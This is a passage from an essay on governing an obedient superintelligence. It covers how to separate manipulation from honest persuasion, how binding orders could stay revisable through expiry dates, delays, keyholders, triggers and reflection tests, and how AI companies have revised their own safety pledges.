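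This reasoning applies less well to moral convictions. Someone can eventually find out whether the successor took bribes, but no record will settle whether an enemy's suffering matters. The council therefore can't estimate how often good arguments would turn up against a true moral belief or a false one.

### Separating manipulation from good argument

Any protection short of total isolation needs a way to recognise manipulation. In *CAST*, his series of forum posts on corrigibility, Harms calls manipulation the hard part of the subject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes manipulation, which influences people without their full awareness or understanding, from rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. It adds that researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart in practice.

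These orders are hard to carry out partly because learning a fact can also change a person's values. A council member who reads a prisoner's diary of eight months alone in a cell learns what happened there, and she may also start to care about people she had ignored. The AI can't allow the first effect and block the second, because the same pages cause both.

A commander could order the AI to block false statements and let through true ones. This test would stop forgeries and invented statistics, and the AI could apply it without deciding who was right about politics or morals. But a persuader can mislead people by choosing which true statements to mention. The trials suggest that the test would leave a persuading AI with most of its influence, since persuasion depended on how many claims it made, and most of them were accurate. Many moral arguments also contain no factual claim to check.

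Openness is another possible test. Smith and colleagues define AI manipulation as covertly steering a person towards an aim hidden from them, so the shield could admit only persuaders who state who they are and what they want. This would expose a flatterer who wants a ministry, but it would also silence honest people with good reason to hide their identity, such as a prison guard who reports abuse anonymously. Openness also doesn't remove the influence. Participants who knew which side Orchinik and Rand's model would argue for still moved part of the way towards it.

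The council could instead have the AI score messages by the manipulative tactics they use. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, distinguishes the harm manipulation does by bypassing people's reasoning from any harm its results may cause. The study found that how often a model used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict whether it changed people's minds. An AI that scored messages by their tactics might therefore flag a clumsy but honest friend and let through a smooth adviser who used no recognisable trick.

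The most promising test is whether the person would endorse the process, but the answer depends on when the AI asks. Bob would approve of the conspiracy content if asked afterwards, and the bigot would refuse to meet his neighbours if asked beforehand.

A better test is to ask the members beforehand about the method alone. They might agree that anyone may try to change their minds by presenting checkable evidence, in front of someone who can reply and with time to think, but that nobody may do it by keeping them awake, threatening their families or pretending to be someone else. They can accept these rules without knowing whose case the rules will help. The zealots could still refuse every method because they see no need for any, and this test gives no reason to overrule them.

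### Screening methods without screening conclusions

The AI can apply some of those rules without considering what the persuader wants the members to believe. Whether a recording is forged doesn't depend on which side it helps, and a threat made for a good cause is still a threat. Rules against forgery, threats, impersonation and drugs would deprive a manipulator of much of their toolkit while barely restricting honest critics.

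These measures would not stop an AI from persuading someone with a large volume of information, which was the most effective method in the trials. But a shield could also limit that volume without judging the content. In the 2026 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues restricted an AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The council could impose the same limits on every AI that speaks to its members, including its own.

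This also has a drawback. People who talked to the slower AI rated its arguments weaker and felt they had learned less, by about 12 points out of 100 on both measures. Some of what they missed was presumably worth knowing. The members could reduce the loss by letting the AI answer at full length when they asked for detail, though a persuader might then learn to provoke questions.

Beyond such rules, it is harder to judge a method of persuasion without also judging its conclusion. Whether an emotional speech is manipulative depends partly on whether the emotion fits the facts, and a speech about torture ought to be upsetting. Whether a selection of evidence is misleading depends on what a fair selection would include, which depends on what is true. An AI that already holds the council's view will tend to see evidence for that view as representative and evidence against it as slanted. Wachowiak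 and colleagues saw something similar on a small scale when their guard AI treated advice to seek the best average return on an investment as possible manipulation of cautious investors.

An outsider could test for this bias with matched pairs. Suppose the AI screens two anonymous letters of equal length and passion, each with one checkable fact. One urges the council to leave office on time, and the other urges it to stay. If the AI stops only the second letter, it is screening letters by their conclusions. The letters must match because an AI that screens fairly might still block more arguments on one side over a year, if that side had more liars.

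The council's order, "Do not let anyone talk us out of this," would fail the test because it protects a particular belief. It tells the AI to stop people from arguing the members out of the belief, but not from arguing them further into it. An order that screened only methods of persuasion would apply the same rules to the council's admirers and critics, and would let an honest critic change the members' minds.

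## Binding orders that can be revised

An honest critic who changes the council members' minds achieves little if the AI keeps enforcing their old views. A commander who wants to protect their values from corruption but still be able to correct them therefore needs a release condition. The options, none of which is reliable alone, could include an expiry date, a delay, the consent of a keyholder, a trigger that limits when the order applies, or a test of what the commander would think after reflection.

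### Expiry dates

Jefferson argued in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, that every law and constitution expires after 19 years. He reasoned that if a whole generation came of age at 21 on the same day and died together 34 years later, it could bind itself only for the years it had left to live, which would be 34 at the start and one near the end. Real generations overlap, so he asked how many years after a decision most of the adults alive at the time would be dead. Tables by the French naturalist Buffon gave 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up. He called enforcing a law for longer "an act of force, and not of right".

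This calculation could let the council's order stand indefinitely if its five members stop ageing, since most of them may never die. Jefferson objected to the dead governing the living, so his objection doesn't apply to a living council bound by its own earlier order, unless we take Parfit's talk of later selves very literally and count the earlier council as dead.

Jefferson's other argument applies better here. He argued that laws should expire even though the living can repeal them, because factions take over legislatures, bribery corrupts them, and the people cannot easily assemble. An expiry date means that a law's supporters have to win a vote to keep it, instead of its opponents having to win one to end it. Repeal would be far harder if a superintelligence resisted it.

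Madison answered in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790) that the same obstacles would obstruct the renewal of good laws. He feared a period with no government at all. He also expected most property rights to lapse with the laws behind them, and property to lose value as each deadline approached. The council's amnesty would weaken in the same way if it expired after five years, because rivals who had disarmed would have good reason to start hiding weapons in year four.

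Madison added that the living inherit benefits as well as burdens. If a generation borrows money to repel an invasion, its grandchildren can fairly repay some of it. Similarly, if the council secured peace with a promise, successors who inherit that peace have some duty to keep the promise.

Madison's solution was to treat people who don't object to an established law as accepting it, though he still liked Jefferson's principle as a "salutary curb" on people who would burden their successors. Under an obedient superintelligence, silence would be a poor sign of acceptance, because people might keep quiet out of fear.

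MacAskill revives the idea in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). He suggests that major new laws and institutions should need reauthorisation after a set period, such as 20 years or a certain amount of computation. Counting computation makes sense if AI brings centuries of change in a few years, but whoever controls the computers could make the period expire early by running useless work. MacAskill finds temporary commitments most compelling where nobody yet knows enough to decide well, as with the rights of AI systems.

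MacAskill's example of success is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Its member countries began in 1964 with interim agreements, under which the United States held 60.1% of the votes but important decisions needed a supermajority. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, the United States had to commit to renegotiating later in return for these favourable terms. Talks began in 1969, and definitive agreements took effect in 1973. MacAskill thinks the temporary terms helped to bring other countries in.

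Intelsat avoided the gap that Madison feared, because its interim arrangements continued during four years of talks. But keeping the old rules in force during talks allows anyone who benefits from them to stall. The United States had some reason to finish, since a global network needs other countries to take part. A council with an obedient superintelligence might lack that reason, because it might not need anyone else's cooperation.

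### Delays that change who decides

Sweden's parliament has to pass a constitutional amendment twice, in the same words, with a general election in between. The wait gives people time to calm down, but the election probably matters more, because voters who dislike the amendment can replace its supporters before the second vote.

If the same five people vote both times, a delay tests only whether they still want the change. Most of the effect of a single conversation with a persuasive AI would fade during a one-year wait, but a love of power may well grow stronger by the second vote.

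The council could let a unanimous vote skip the wait for urgent corrections, but five members who had become corrupt together would vote unanimously and could skip it too.

### Keyholders

Parfit's young Russian used a keyholder when he made his document revocable only with his wife's consent. She was a good choice because she cared about the man he had been, but she also had to live with him after he changed, when he could press her every day to consent.

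A keyholder is barely a check on a commander who can appoint or dismiss them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, August 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this, saying the team remains. Either way, a company can reorganise its own assessors whenever it likes.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve some of the company's risk reports. The trustees elect their own successors, which makes it harder for managers to pack the trust with friends but leaves outsiders no easy way to correct a trust that goes wrong.

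Having several keyholders helps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corrupted council has a 20% chance of capturing any one keyholder, and that each keyholder has an 80% chance of approving a justified release.

| Consent needed | Corrupted council gets its release | Deserving council gets its release |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 20% | 80% |
| Five of seven | 0.5% | 85% |
| All seven | 0.001% | 21% |

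Requiring five of seven keyholders is better than relying on one on both counts. But these figures assume that the council captures each keyholder independently, and a superintelligence that could find one person's weakness could probably find everyone's. So the AI would have to refuse to help the council spy on or influence the keyholders.

The keyholder could also be an AI, such as an untouched copy of the one the council first approved. Nobody would have flattered or threatened it, but it might, like the tests for drift, misclassify an improvement in the members' values as corruption. In their lock-in study for Forethought, Finnveden and colleagues suggest that tools for reading an AI's thoughts could detect doubts about an institution's original principles, and that the AI's designers could then usually modify it. A keyholder modified this way could never approve a correction to those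 principles.

### Triggers

An order can also be written to take effect only when a particular event occurs, as psychiatric directives are. The council's trigger might be any proposal to postpone an election. The order would then restrict very little in ordinary times, and the members would seldom need to be released from it.

AI companies have tried setting triggers for themselves. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) required stricter safeguards once a model reached certain levels of capability. Anthropic (2026) reported that these levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models appear before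 such studies finish.

The company also had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could mean very costly safeguards or even a pause. A council would have a similar reason to describe a postponed election as a rescheduled one. Someone other than its members therefore has to decide when the trigger has occurred.

### Reflection tests

A reflection test asks whether the commander would endorse the change after learning more and thinking longer. The best-known version is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He proposed that a superintelligence should act on what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", where those wishes agreed. A council could use the same idea on a smaller scale to decide when to release its five members.

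This test is appealing because it is meant to directly distinguish corruption from correction. A member who wanted to stay in office because a flatterer had invented a massacre would drop the request once she knew the truth. If the massacre was real, learning more would make her more certain.

But nobody can observe the wiser member, so the AI has to predict what she would conclude. It must first decide what she would learn, in what order, and what counts as thinking better. The member who has come to discount the suffering of enemies might recover her sympathy if she spent six months reading prisoners' letters, or become harder still if she spent them studying what the enemy had done to her own people. An AI that chose the letters because they would restore her sympathy would already have decided that her new view was a corruption, when the test was supposed to determine whether it was.

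The test therefore leaves the AI to make the judgment that the council hoped to settle on Monday. The members also could not easily check the result. If the AI reported that wiser versions of them would stay in office, a corrupted council would be happy to believe it.

The five might also still disagree after reflection. If release required all of them to agree, one zealot could keep the order in force.

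The members could do the reflecting themselves, in public, with critics who could reply. They might reason badly, but other people could see how they reached their conclusions. The AI's prediction could still be useful as advice to the keyholders if the AI showed how the answer changed with different reading material.

### What AI developers did with their own pledges

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, AI companies' safety policies share features including both conditions for halting development and plans for updating the policies. The companies have updated their policies considerably.

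Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it couldn't provide them. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped this pledge in February 2026. It also moved a higher security standard, meant to stop governments from stealing Anthropic's models, from the company's own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular risk reports, along with safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Semafor contrasted this more flexible approach with the company tying itself "to the mast".

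Anthropic's old pledge already had an escape clause in a footnote. Williams and Freund explain that the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it do so if any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still thought the pledge was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

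Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less responsible developers might take the lead. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, but came to think it was better than retaining a promise the company would not follow. They may be right, but a company that had come to care more about revenue could have made the same argument, and outsiders would have struggled to tell the difference.

Other developers have also left themselves room to change their commitments. According to The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), OpenAI added a clause that lets it lower its safety standards if a rival releases a model first. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, after one of its models came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. The new rules could be stricter, but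 this is an awkward time for a company to edit its own limits. A review covered by Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) found that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily and without waiting for others. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that, as an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that maintaining this wait as AI research accelerates would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks,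 and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

Amodei also wants a law requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Who controls the wait matters as much as its length, because Anthropic can end its own experiment at any time but could not end a legal waiting period.

A pledge that its author can amend is worth roughly what the author would lose by amending it. Anthropic's pledge had some value by this measure. It led the company to build better filters against weapons misuse, and helped to inspire laws that require developers to publish safety frameworks. The company also lost some people's trust by dropping it. But Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already built, and gave up its promises about more dangerous future models because they looked too hard to keep alone. A council with an obedient superintelligence would have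 no customers or regulators whose trust it could lose, so a pledge it could amend by itself would be worth almost nothing.

### A design for the council of five

The design below combines several release conditions. It is an illustration, and nobody has tested it.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Scope | The five must give up office and control of the AI on the agreed date. Neither they nor the AI may commit any act on a list of tortures. They may not issue orders that outlast their term, or use the AI to spy on or influence the keyholders. |
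| Term | The members' duty to leave ends a year after independent inspectors confirm that they have gone. The torture ban continues after the handover until an elected parliament votes to change or drop it, which needs only a simple majority. |
| Delay | The council must pass any change twice, in the same words, a year apart. Three of the seven keyholders leave office between the votes, and new ones replace them. |
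| Keyholders | Courts, opposition parties and a neighbouring country choose seven people before the council takes command, and later choose their replacements. Five must consent to a change. They control the AI's computers, and can withhold the AI from the successors but never return it to the five. |
| Release test | No change may give the five more power, money, legal protection or time in office. The keyholders hear both sides of any other proposal in public. The AI checks facts but does not recommend a verdict. |
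| Emergency halt | Any member or keyholder can stop enforcement at once, but the council then loses the use of the AI until five keyholders restart it. |

The AI never has to fight its engineers under this design. It refuses forbidden orders, and if the members won't leave, the keyholders cut off their access. The halt would let ambulance crews use their stretchers again without letting the council gain from switching off its enforcer. The members can also treat people better than the order requires without asking permission, because the order doesn't require punishing or confining anyone.

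### A member whom power has corrupted

In the third year, the member in charge of the police comes to believe that the country can't manage without the five. She wins over two colleagues, and this majority asks for two more years in office. The AI refuses without considering their reasons, because they would gain from the change. It gives the same answer when she proposes that the five stay on as "advisers" with access to the AI.

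Next she asks to remove sleep deprivation from the list of tortures, so that the police can use it to question a terrorist. None of the five obviously gains from the change, so the proposal goes forward. She has to win a second vote a year later and persuade five keyholders, three of them new. At the hearing, lawyers show that most of the prisoners she wants to question are her political opponents, and the keyholders refuse.

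She could still get around the order by bribing keyholders through human agents, or by helping a friend win the succession and governing through him. Another problem is that the five would have to leave even if she were right that the successors were planning a massacre. The keyholders could withhold the AI from the successors, but someone would have to keep the country running in the meantime, and the seven keyholders might come to enjoy their power too.

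### A member who has discovered a moral error

After reading a prisoner's diary, another member concludes that long solitary confinement is torture, although it isn't on the list. The council can end the practice the next day by an ordinary vote, without a release.

An error is harder to correct when the order itself enforces it. Suppose the list bans giving anyone medication against their will. The member then meets a patient like the Dutch teacher, who had asked for such treatment in advance, and decides that the ban wrongs some of the people it was meant to protect.

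None of the five gains from an exception, so her proposal passes the first part of the release test. If she can persuade two colleagues, she has about an 85% chance of getting enough keyholders to agree, assuming the earlier invented figures are right. But patients have to go without treatment for at least a year. The emergency halt would end the ban sooner, but it would also stop all the AI's other work for the council.

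She would do worse if almost everyone, including the keyholders, thought all forced treatment was barbaric, because she would lose every vote however good her argument was. Her best chance would come after the handover, when she could campaign for an exception that a newly elected parliament could adopt by a simple majority, without the consent of the keyholders or the AI.
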